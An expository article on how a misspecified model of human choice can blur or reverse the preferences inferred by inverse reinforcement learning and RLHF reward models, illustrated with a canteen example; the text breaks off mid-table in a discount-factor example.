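# When a Wrong Model of Human Behavior Reverses the Preference Inferred from It

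## What does it mean to infer a preference backwards?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists do this when they estimate demand from sales, streaming services when they pick the next video from a viewer's history, and AI developers when they train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Because they cannot observe preferences directly, they all need an assumption about how preferences lead to behavior. A wrong assumption can make a strong preference look weak, or even reverse it, so that a person appears to want something she would rather avoid.

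Suppose a canteen serves a curry and a salad, and a woman takes the salad. To infer that she prefers salad, an observer has to assume that both dishes were available, that she knew what was in them, and that she took the one she wanted. Her tray would look the same if the curry had sold out before she arrived, but then her lunch would be no evidence about which dish she likes better. It would also look the same if she wrongly believed that the curry contained peanuts, in which case she may have avoided the dish she would have enjoyed more.

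A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number that represents how much the person wants it. A *human model* (usually called a behavioral model in the technical literature) is the assumed rule by which those wants produce choices, ratings or actions. *Misspecification* is any difference between the human model and the process that produced the data.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, put the problem compactly. Call the person's true reward function R\*, the process that really turns it into behavior g, and the human model f. The learner, meaning whoever or whatever does the inferring, observes g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R_h that would have produced the same behavior under the model:

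$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

If the human model differs from how the person actually chooses, the learner may still find a reward function that fits the data perfectly. That reward function belongs to an imaginary person who follows the model and happens to behave like the real one. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the learner has inferred the real person's preferences. In some settings, the same behavior fits a reward function and its exact opposite equally well.

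Misspecification is unlikely to be removed altogether. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. In practice, we therefore need to know which errors do serious harm.

### The standard human models

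Most methods assume that people choose what they want, with some noise. The usual version is the *Boltzmann-rational* model. A person who faces a set of options C chooses option a with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{b \in C} e^{\beta r(b)}}$$

where r is the reward function and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. With two options, and β set to 1, the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry* model:

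$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Under Bradley–Terry, a learner can infer the difference in reward between A and B by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of their choice frequencies. The learner therefore infers that a person prefers whichever option they chose more often. If anything leads the person to choose the option they want less in more than half of cases, the learner will infer the reverse of their actual preference.

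*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) applies such models to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. IRL starts from the policy, or from samples of it, and searches for the reward function behind it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common models of the person. In the first, she acts optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, she is more likely to take an action the more total reward it leads to, provided she acts optimally afterwards. In the third, maximal causal entropy, she trades reward against keeping her actions varied. They compare IRL with revealed preference in economics and distinguish two reasons for using IRL. An engineer who wants a robot to copy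 a demonstrator can accept a false reward function as long as the copying works, but someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve needs the correct one.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers show people several outputs of a language model and ask which is best, fit a *reward model* that scores outputs in line with the answers, and then train the language model to score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application, had labelers pick the best of four texts. It fitted the reward model with the Boltzmann formula at β = 1, which for two texts would be Bradley–Terry. When training the language model, it subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model (the KL penalty), which helped keep the text coherent and on topic. The human model in RLHF thus assumes that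 the text raters pick more often is the one they want more.

### Blurring and reversal

Suppose the woman at the canteen does prefer the curry. When both dishes are on offer and she thinks about the choice, she takes the curry on 80 days out of 100. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry learner would infer in three situations if its only data were the dishes she ate.

| What happens at the canteen | Curry / salad, per 100 days | Inferred gap (curry minus salad) | Effect |
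|---|---|---|---|
| Both dishes are there and she thinks about it | 80 / 20 | +1.39 | None |
| On five days in six she is distracted and takes either dish at random | 55 / 45 | +0.20 | Blurring |
| The curry has sold out on half of the days | 40 / 60 | −0.41 | Reversal |

Her preference is the same in every row. Distraction moves the frequencies closer to an even split, so the learner infers a much weaker liking for curry but gets its direction right. This error is called *blurring*, where the inferred preference is weaker or less certain than the true one. Sold-out curry causes a worse error, *reversal*, where the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one. On 50 days she eats salad because there is nothing else, and on the other 50 she chooses curry 40 times and salad 10 times. Salad leads 60 to 40 overall, so the learner concludes that she prefers it.

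More data helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. A true rate of 55 in 100 is so close to an even split that a learner with only 100 days of records could infer the wrong preference by chance, and a few thousand days would make that error very unlikely. But if the canteen often runs out of curry, a few thousand days of records would only make the learner more confident that she prefers salad. The second problem requires a better human model. A learner that knew on which days the curry ran out could exclude them and recover the 80/20 split from the same records.

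A wrong rationality parameter is the clearest case of blurring. If the learner assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, the inferred gap in the first row halves to 0.69. Assuming too low a β exaggerates the gap. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that in IRL, a learner with the wrong positive value of β still ranks all policies correctly if the person is Boltzmann-rational.

### How much of the preference reverses

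A *pairwise reversal* swaps the order of two options, as in the last row of the table. Many learners treat reward as a weighted sum of features, and a *weight reversal* gives one of those weights the wrong sign. A *full reversal* reverses the whole ranking.

Reversing a weight and reversing a ranking are separate errors, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the woman gives a spicy dish 3 points and takes off 1 point for each extra euro it costs. If the curry is spicy and costs two euros more than the mild salad, it beats the salad by 1 point. A learner who sets the weight on spice at 1.5 has only blurred it, since the sign is still right, but now ranks the curry half a point below the salad. A learner who believes she enjoys paying more has reversed the weight on price, but still ranks the curry first. That mistake does no harm at this canteen, but it does a good deal of harm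 once the learner is choosing restaurants for her. A full reversal would describe someone who dislikes spice and likes high prices.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports something close to a weight reversal in trained reward models. Superficial features of an answer, such as verbosity, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's preferences. Because these are correlations rather than weights, and −0.12 is small, this is better evidence that the reward models overrated such features than that people strongly dislike them. But the signs differ, so training a language model against those reward models would encourage it to add features that people, if anything, mildly disliked.

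### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how far an inferred reward function is from the true one, especially for reversals, because it depends on the size of the rewards, while a preference lies in their order and proportions. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the rewards the two functions assign. Suppose one function gives curry and salad the rewards (0.01, −0.01) and another gives them (−0.01, 0.01). These functions rank the dishes in opposite order, yet the distance between them is only about 0.03. Two functions with rewards (1, −1) and (100, −100) are about 140 apart, even though the order and proportions are the same in both.

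*STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), proposed a family of measures that remove the irrelevant parts first. The version Skalse and Abate use has three steps.

1. Strip out whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies. One such part is a bonus for entering a situation that the person pays back, after discounting, on leaving it. Another is a shift of reward among the possible results of an action that leaves its average unchanged. Of all the versions of the reward function that differ only in these ways, keep the smallest.
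2. Divide by its length, so that scale no longer counts.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two standardized functions, s(R₁) and s(R₂):

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite ways. The two pairs of canteen rewards above now score 1 and 0, as they should.

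A distance of exactly 0.5 separates any real preference from complete indifference. If we picture two standardized rewards as arrows of equal length, the natural meaning of "unrelated" is that they stand at right angles. Their distance is then √2/2, or about 0.71, although Skalse and Abate describe a distance of about 0.5 as the sign of unrelated rewards. The arrows point in broadly opposite directions only when the distance is above 0.71.

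The measure is useful because it is tied to consequences. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance bounds, from above and below, the worst loss a person could suffer when someone optimizes the second reward function instead of the first, relative to the range of outcomes possible for her. Estimates from samples can be inaccurate, however. The researchers tried a version without the halving, which runs from 0 to 2, on a simulated robot arm. The true reward with its sign flipped scored 1.71 and a random reward 1.38, which is the right order. But a reward equivalent to the true one scored 0.90 instead of 0, probably because sampling noise can only add to the total. The calculation also needs the true reward function as an input, so it suits proofs and simulations, where the researcher knows that function, but can't be used on a real user whose preferences are still in question.

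### What happens when a system optimizes the result

An inferred preference that stays in a notebook does little harm either way. The difference between blurring and reversal becomes serious when a system acts on it, and RLHF allows an exact comparison. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the best policy when training balances reward against the KL penalty. The new probability of a text y is proportional to

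$$\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where ρ is the original language model's probability and λ is the weight of the penalty. Consider a text that raters like, with r/λ = 2. Training makes it about 7.4 times as likely, relative to a neutral text. If the reward model has blurred every reward to a tenth of its true size, the factor drops to 1.2. The developers have spent their money on a model that behaves much like the one they started with. If the reward model has reversed every reward, the liked text becomes 7.4 times *less* likely, and the 7.4-fold boost goes to texts that raters dislike just as strongly.

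Stronger optimization widens the gap. Cutting λ to a tenth fully corrects the uniformly blurred case, because only the ratio r/λ matters. In the reversed case, the same cut pushes the model further towards the worst text it can write. In general, optimizing a fully reversed reward function perfectly produces the worst possible policy under the true one.

OpenAI produced an example by accident in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. When the method worked, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time. But a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards negative sentiment while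 keeping it close to natural language. The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening passage was. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's public account, describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord.

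The cause was a bug, not a wrong human model. The labelers had judged the texts as asked, and the reward model had evidently learned what they disliked, since the flipped training produced that kind of text. When a wrong human model causes a reversal, the sign goes wrong earlier, while the learner is inferring the reward, and the code can be working as its programmers intended.

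## When does a wrong human model only blur the preference?

Many errors in the human model leave the sign of a preference alone. Plain carelessness is the simplest. Suppose the woman at the canteen orders on a touchscreen and presses the wrong button on a fraction e of days, whichever dish she wanted. If she wants the curry with probability p, the records show curry with probability

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

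because a recorded curry is either a curry she wanted or a salad she keyed in wrongly. Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Wrong presses therefore multiply the preferred dish's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below one half, so the dish she prefers stays ahead. At one half, the records contain no information about her preference, and above one half, every inferred preference is reversed. With her true rate of 80 curries in 100 days, a Bradley–Terry learner would infer the following:

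| Share of orders flipped (e) | Curries recorded per 100 days | Inferred gap (curry minus salad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | +1.39 |
| 0.1 | 74 | +1.05 |
| 0.3 | 62 | +0.49 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 38 | −0.49 |

When e is below one half, a learner who knows e can recover the true lead by dividing the observed lead by 1 − 2e. This requires more data, and at e = 0.3 a preference that is close to even takes about six times as many answers as at e = 0.

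Inattention alone can't raise e above one half. Someone who picks at random still presses the right button half the time, so picking at random on a share q of days has the same effect as e = q/2. A reversal requires something that steers her towards the dish she doesn't want.

### Mistakes that lean one way

The one-half threshold applies when mistakes are equally common in both directions. If a fraction e₁ of wanted curries turn into salads, and a fraction e₂ of wanted salads turn into curries, the recorded rate of curry is p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₂. When the only errors come from curry selling out, e₂ is zero and the threshold for e₁ is lower. With p = 0.8, the inferred preference reverses if curry runs out on more than 37.5% of days. A weaker preference reverses at a lower error rate, so with p = 0.6, running out on 17% of days is enough.

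A low average error rate doesn't rule out a reversal either, because the guarantee applies to each pair separately. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers from a language model. They flip 5% of their judgments on 950 pairs and 70% on the other 50, where the worse answer is unusually persuasive. Their overall error rate is about 8%, but on those 50 pairs the factor 1 − 2e is −0.4, so a true preference of 80 to 20 appears as 38 to 62.

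### A wrong rationality parameter

A wrong positive value of the rationality parameter β does not change the ranking, because choice frequencies depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward. A learner who assumes the value β_L therefore multiplies every difference in reward, including those between the total rewards of long plans, by the same positive number, β/β_L.

Skalse and Abate also proved that the learner isn't guaranteed to rank all policies correctly under any other departure from the Boltzmann-rational model. This standard is strict, since swapping even two mediocre policies counts as a failure. A learner using this model can still identify the best policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally. How often she makes each mistake doesn't otherwise matter. But a learner that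 assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee of identifying even the best policies if that assumption is wrong in any way.

The person's β also has to be the same throughout the data. Suppose the woman likes curry 3 points more than salad, and soup 1 point more than salad. If she is tired whenever she compares curry with salad (β = 0.2) and alert when she compares soup with salad (β = 1), a learner who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer gaps of 0.6 for curry and 1 for soup. The learner correctly infers that she prefers both to salad, but wrongly concludes that she prefers soup to curry.

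### Noise in the record

Sometimes the choices are accurate but the description of the options is not. Suppose a dish's rating changes by b points for each extra euro it costs, where b is negative if people dislike paying more, and a researcher fits a straight line to ratings and prices. The recorded price is the true price plus a random error that is unrelated to the price and to the rating. This is *classical measurement error*. With enough data, the fitted slope approaches

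$$b \times \frac{\text{variance of true prices}}{\text{variance of true prices} + \text{variance of the error}}$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the slope shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. If the errors vary as much as the prices do, a true slope of −2 is estimated as −1.

This protection depends on the error being unrelated to the true value. If people reported drinking less as they actually drank more, the slope would change sign. The protection also applies only when there is a single feature, because with two related features, an error in one can distort the weight on the other.

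Extra noise in the choices has a similar effect in logit models, the family to which Bradley–Terry belongs, because they measure each weight relative to the noise. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, simulated choices driven by two unrelated features and then left one of them out of the fitted model. The weight on the other fell from 1.000 to 0.664. The average effect of that feature on the probability of choosing was 0.129 both before and after, so the smaller weight still predicted behavior well. (Leaving out a feature that *is* related to the others can reverse a sign.)

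### The wrong curve from reward to choice

A *link function* is the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing one option over another. Bradley–Terry assumes this curve is logistic, but random flips change its shape. If each answer is flipped with probability e = 0.1, even an overwhelming preference can't show up in more than 90% of answers. The curve flattens most at the top, so strong preferences shrink more than weak ones in the inferred rewards. This can make the inferred ranking wrong even when the better option is chosen more often in every observed pair.

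Suppose the woman's true rewards are 5 for curry, 4 for pasta, 2 for soup and 0 for salad. The canteen's survey asks her about pasta against soup, soup against salad, and curry against salad, and she flips 10% of her answers. The pasta-soup and soup-salad gaps each shrink from 2 to about 1.42, so pasta appears to be 2.83 above salad. The curry-salad gap shrinks from 5 to 2.14. The learner therefore concludes that she prefers pasta to curry, although she rates curry one point higher and her error rate is well below one half.

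The reversal depends as much on the missing comparisons as on the wrong curve. If the survey had asked about all six pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit would have ranked the dishes by their total wins, and with enough answers the better of any two dishes would have had more wins.

Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), worked out when a wrong link does no such harm. They assumed that the outcome depends on the features only through one weighted sum, which here would be the reward. They then proved that the estimated weights approach the true ones multiplied by a common number, under three conditions:

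1. The measure of misfit that the method minimizes is convex, or bowl-shaped.
2. Its expected value has a proper minimum.
3. Among options with the same weighted sum, the average of any other combination of features changes in a straight line as that sum changes.

The common number is positive if people choose an option more often the more they want it. Logistic regression satisfies the first condition, and the second normally holds when choices are noisy. The third depends on which options people face. It holds if the options' features follow a multivariate normal distribution or any other elliptical distribution. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecifications*, had reached a similar result for choices among several options. According to Cramer, Ruud conceded that this result rested on an assumption "too restrictive to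 be generally applicable".

Human choice data usually break the third condition. Many features are yes-or-no, such as whether a dish contains meat, and such features can't form an elliptical cloud. The options also don't appear at random. A cook plans the menu, a ranking algorithm chooses what appears on the screen, and in RLHF a language model writes both answers. The assumption of a single weighted sum is just as doubtful. If people tend to pick whatever is listed first, for example, list position affects their choices without affecting how much they want anything.

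A misspecified model can preserve the signs of the weights under weaker conditions than it needs to preserve their proportions. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, derived conditions, which he describes as easily satisfied, under which a misspecified logit model still gets the sign of a weight right. In his simulations, a true weight of −2 was estimated as −0.93 when the model ignored large random differences in how people valued the options, and as −0.80 when it ignored that some people choose more noisily than others. Every estimated weight had the correct sign, but in the first case, intervals designed to contain the true value 80% of the time practically never did.

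Another solution is not to assume a particular curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, trains language models on comparisons while treating the link between reward differences and choices as an unknown rising curve, which one of his methods fits along with the model. He seeks the highest average reward within a fixed limit on how far the model drifts from the original. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which model is best under that limit, so uniform blurring does no harm. He still has to assume that choices depend only on reward differences.

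Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use even less of the data. Their algorithm makes a small random change to a policy, asks a judge many times whether the new or the old version gives better results, and takes a majority vote. It then moves the policy in the direction of the change if the new version wins, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The link only has to rise steadily, equal one half when the rewards are equal, and treat the two sides alike.

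However, a policy can win most comparisons and still be worse on average. Suppose a safe policy always earns 1 point, while a risky one earns 10 points 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. An almost perfect judge who sees one result from each will prefer the safe policy about 60% of the time, although the risky one earns four times as much on average. If the judge compares batches of ten results, the risky policy wins about 95% of the time. Zhang and Ying use such batches to handle the problem, but concede that people may not be able to add up a large batch accurately.

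### Is a nearly right model good enough?

Each result so far concerns one kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a human model close to the truth leads to a reward function close to the truth, whatever kind of error the model contains. They described the reward function by a list of parameters θ and measured its error by squared Euclidean distance. They measured the human model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

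The first main result, Theorem 2, is discouraging. For any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as we like, in every situation and for every reward function. The observed actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

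In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. She wants low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann-rational model with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around a particular number, here 1. When the learner sees her choose 1, it infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0, which completely reverses her preference. The human model is still almost right, because the interval can be so narrow that she hardly ever chooses a number in it.

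This is also why the result is less alarming than it sounds. The proof places the person's quirks at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe. Each of those actions is among her most likely, but together they are not typical of her behavior. A large new sample would be spread over the whole range, with more low numbers than high ones, and would lead the learner towards the right θ.

Theorem 3 is the encouraging counterpart. It bounds the expected error by the average divergence between the person's real behavior π\* and the model's prediction π̃, in the situations she actually visits:

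$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

Here θ\* is the true list of parameters, θ̃ is the inferred one, and c is a positive number from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. This assumption requires that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curve downwards everywhere by at least c. The plot then has at most one peak. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to vanilla to switch to vanilla.

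The bound is linear in the squared error, so to halve the bound on the error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. A true weight of 0.5 would normally keep its sign, but a weight of 0.1 might not.

Hong and colleagues also found a simple case that violates the assumption. In a three-by-three grid, going up from the center is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The plot for "up" has two peaks. The move is just as attractive at θ = 1 as at θ = 9, so a learner that sees the person go up can't tell whether θ is low or high.

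The assumption is also demanding because, as stated, it has to hold for every action. A Bradley–Terry model with two or more features fails it, since one choice between two dishes gives no information about changes to the weights that leave the gap between those dishes the same. This looks fixable, because with plenty of data the argument only needs the curve to bend downwards on average over everything observed.

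### The gridworld and Lunar Lander experiments

Hong and colleagues then checked whether errors stay small in practice. Their first simulations used three grids of 8 by 4 cells, with walls, lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance and headed for the goal too boldly. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. In all three grids, small differences between the model and the simulated person led to small errors in the inferred value.

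This test cannot show whether a wrong human model would reverse the inferred preference between the goal and the waypoint. The waypoint was worth 1, and the learner was restricted to values between 1 and 4 for the goal, so it could overestimate or underestimate the goal's value but could never infer that the person preferred the waypoint.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game. The researchers ran each test on 10 independent samples of 10,000 observations. Again, the error in the inferred position shrank as the error in the model did.

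Finally, the researchers recorded 10 real people and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a human model that played almost perfectly and mixed in more and more of the imitated human play. The inferred position improved steadily, with no sudden failures. This is the paper's best evidence that better models help, but it is limited because the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behavior it was meant to predict. A real modeler has to guess which human quirk to add next and may guess wrong.

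### The objections

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this analysis. First, it measures error by Euclidean distance, which can be tiny between rewards that rank the options in opposite orders, as the curry and salad rewards showed earlier. An error that is small in Theorem 3's sense may therefore still reverse the preference. Second, Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is untrue in most real problems. Third, they rely on strong log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate call "rather opaque" and "left mostly unexamined". Hong and colleagues partly anticipated all three objections. They listed better distance measures and ambiguous rewards as future work, and warned that anyone who relied on the bound where log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

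With their own distance, which ignores the size of rewards, Skalse and Abate reach a much gloomier conclusion. They prove that for any human model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, there are reward functions with almost opposite rankings that produce almost identical behavior. Boltzmann rationality is such a model. No limit on the error in predicted behavior, however strict, can then guarantee the right direction. (A slightly wrong discount rate, or a slightly wrong picture of how the environment works, can also do serious damage.)

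In the canteen, for example, a woman who very slightly prefers curry might choose it 50.1% of the time, while one who very slightly prefers salad might choose curry 49.9% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to mistake one for the other. That is the worst possible mistake by Skalse and Abate's measure, but negligible by Hong and colleagues'.

The appropriate measure depends on how the result is used. If a system weighs her taste in food against her budget and her health, a tiny weight with the wrong sign will rarely change its decision. If the system only chooses between the two dishes, it will serve her the wrong one every day, though the difference will hardly matter to her. The danger is greater when a system extrapolates a weak preference far beyond the data, because a person who barely cares about a little more spice may care a great deal about being served the hottest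 curry the kitchen can make.

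## Can behavior alone tell a preference from its opposite?

Behavior can't distinguish a preference from its opposite without some assumption about how people choose. The error rates, rationality parameters and link functions in the last section all relied on the assumption that people usually take what they want. A more cautious learner might drop that assumption and try to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it from the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this fails even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

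They split a person into her reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her skill at getting what she wants, along with all her biases and mistakes. Her behavior is the policy p(R). The planner does the same job as a human model, except that the learner now has to infer it.

### Two minus signs

Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats a reward function the way p would treat its negative:

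$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

If p picks the best option, −p picks the worst. Applying the opposite planner to the opposite reward gives

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

so the two minus signs cancel and the behavior is the same.

Suppose one woman values curry at 1, soup at 0 and salad at −1, and always chooses the dish she values most. Another values curry at −1, soup at 0 and salad at 1, and always chooses the dish she values least. Both eat curry, or soup if the curry sells out, even though curry is the first woman's favorite dish and the second's least favorite. They make the same choice from every menu, so observing more of their choices, even in other canteens, won't show which woman prefers curry.

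The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. For a single choice, changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. A learner that requires β to be positive rules out the second woman before it receives any data.

The opposite preference is the most striking alternative that fits the same behavior, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can fit any behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward and still produce the observed behavior.

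### Why the simpler explanation doesn't help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Suppose the shortest program for the true planner and reward is a million bits long, and an instruction to negate both takes 20 bits. The opposite pair then needs at most 1,000,020 bits. Negating both again restores the original, so the two lengths differ by at most 20 bits, and either could be the shorter.

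Some absurd explanations are also very short. In one, the woman wants nothing and her planner follows a fixed script. In another, she gets a point for doing whatever she does, and her planner picks the action that earns the point. A third reverses both signs, so she loses a point for doing whatever she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest score. Any explanation that fits her behavior can also be used to generate it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. These three add only a few lines to such a program, so they are among the simplest explanations that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch an argument that penalizing slow programs as well as long ones wouldn't rule these explanations out.

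All of this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, which would make the true pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating both the planner and the reward add only a few bits. The result about opposites follows directly from that definition. The restriction is mild, since ordinary programming languages have a minus sign.

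A better objection is that a small difference in length can still be decisive. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an advantage of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. Physicists could also add two canceling minus signs to any theory, but they don't conclude that Occam's razor is useless. If the true pair is the one without the extra signs, we should be able to identify it with the razor.

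However, which pair needs the extra signs depends on the language. Economists usually describe people as maximizing utility, while control engineers describe machines as minimizing cost. In a language built around costs, the planner that minimizes may be the shorter one, and the numbers it minimizes are the negative of what the person wants. The comparison with physics also fails because two versions of a theory that make the same predictions are equally useful to a physicist. The two versions of the woman make the same predictions too, but a system that maximizes the inferred reward would serve her curry under one and salad under the other.

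Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the planner and reward people would consider reasonable are much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. They point out that a reasonable pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are biased. These points are good evidence that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too, and a person's real wants and habits might still be the shortest way to generate it. The result about opposites holds whether or not the conjecture is true.

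### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which it can't get from observation alone. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

The weak assumption that people choose the best option more often than any other is enough to rule out the opposite planner, which seeks out the worst option.

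Knowing a single preference can also help. If the learner knows that the woman prefers fresh food to spoiled food, it can reject any reward function that ranks spoiled food higher, including the exact opposite of her true one. Anchor comparisons, whose right answers the learner knows independently of the human model, use the same idea. But this doesn't rule out a partial reversal. Her planner might pick the best option at lunch and the worst one when she is on her phone at night. If the learner also reverses her night-time rewards, it gets the same behavior as before, and knowing that she prefers fresh food doesn't rule this out. To do that, the learner has to assume something about how her choices at night relate to her choices at lunch.

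The way a person reaches a decision might also be evidence of what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means she stays in and compares hands. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, think from his manner that he has the winning cards, and want to flatter him by losing. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites for this hand.

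An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell which preference she has. In one version, she calls if the cards give her more than a 50% chance of winning. In the other, she calls if Bob's behavior suggests that her chance is below 50%. But the observer would have to know which quantity in the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's behavior, and these quantities aren't labeled in a human brain. It would be easier to tell by watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards, provided the observer assumes that she then plays to get what she wants.

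### When the human model is almost right

Most IRL methods avoid the opposite planner by fixing the human model in advance. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the inferred preference can still be if that model is very close to the truth. Their Theorem 3 shows that reward functions with opposite rankings can produce almost identical behavior, as with the two women in the last section who chose curry on 50.1% and 49.9% of days.

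Requiring every reward function to have some minimum length does not exclude people who are nearly indifferent, because a function can be padded with points that have no effect on choice, as in the proof of Theorem 3. For example, one woman's reward function might give curry 100.01 points and salad 99.99, while another's gives curry 99.99 and salad 100.01. The extra 100 points per dish make both functions long but don't affect either woman's choices. With β = 1, the first woman takes curry 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%.

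The minimum has to apply to the gap between the dishes. If everyone prefers one dish to the other by at least 1 point, a woman who prefers curry takes it at least 73% of the time, and one who prefers salad takes curry at most 27% of the time. A human model whose predictions are off by a few percentage points can't mistake one preference for the other. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate concede that their proof of the basic version only shows a problem for rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. The proof is therefore compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound on the size of the error.

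### A small error in the discount factor

Theorem 4 is more worrying because it also applies to strong preferences. It concerns the *discount factor*, which sets how much value a reward loses when it comes later. At a factor of 0.90, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value. Economists' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is likely to get the factor at least slightly wrong.

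Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a three-state example. A woman at her office can go straight home or stop at a café on the way. She gets 0 points for going straight home, 1 for entering the café, and 0 for leaving it. Her real discount factor is 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.90.

Now build a rival reward function. Pick a number x, add 0.90x to the reward for entering the café, and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. This is the kind of bonus and repayment that STARC strips out, because at a discount factor of 0.90 the two cancel exactly. With x = 200, the numbers are as follows:

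| Reward function | Entering the café | Leaving the café | Value of the café route at 0.90 | Value of the café route at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 181 | −200 | 181 − 180 = 1 | 181 − 182 = −1 |

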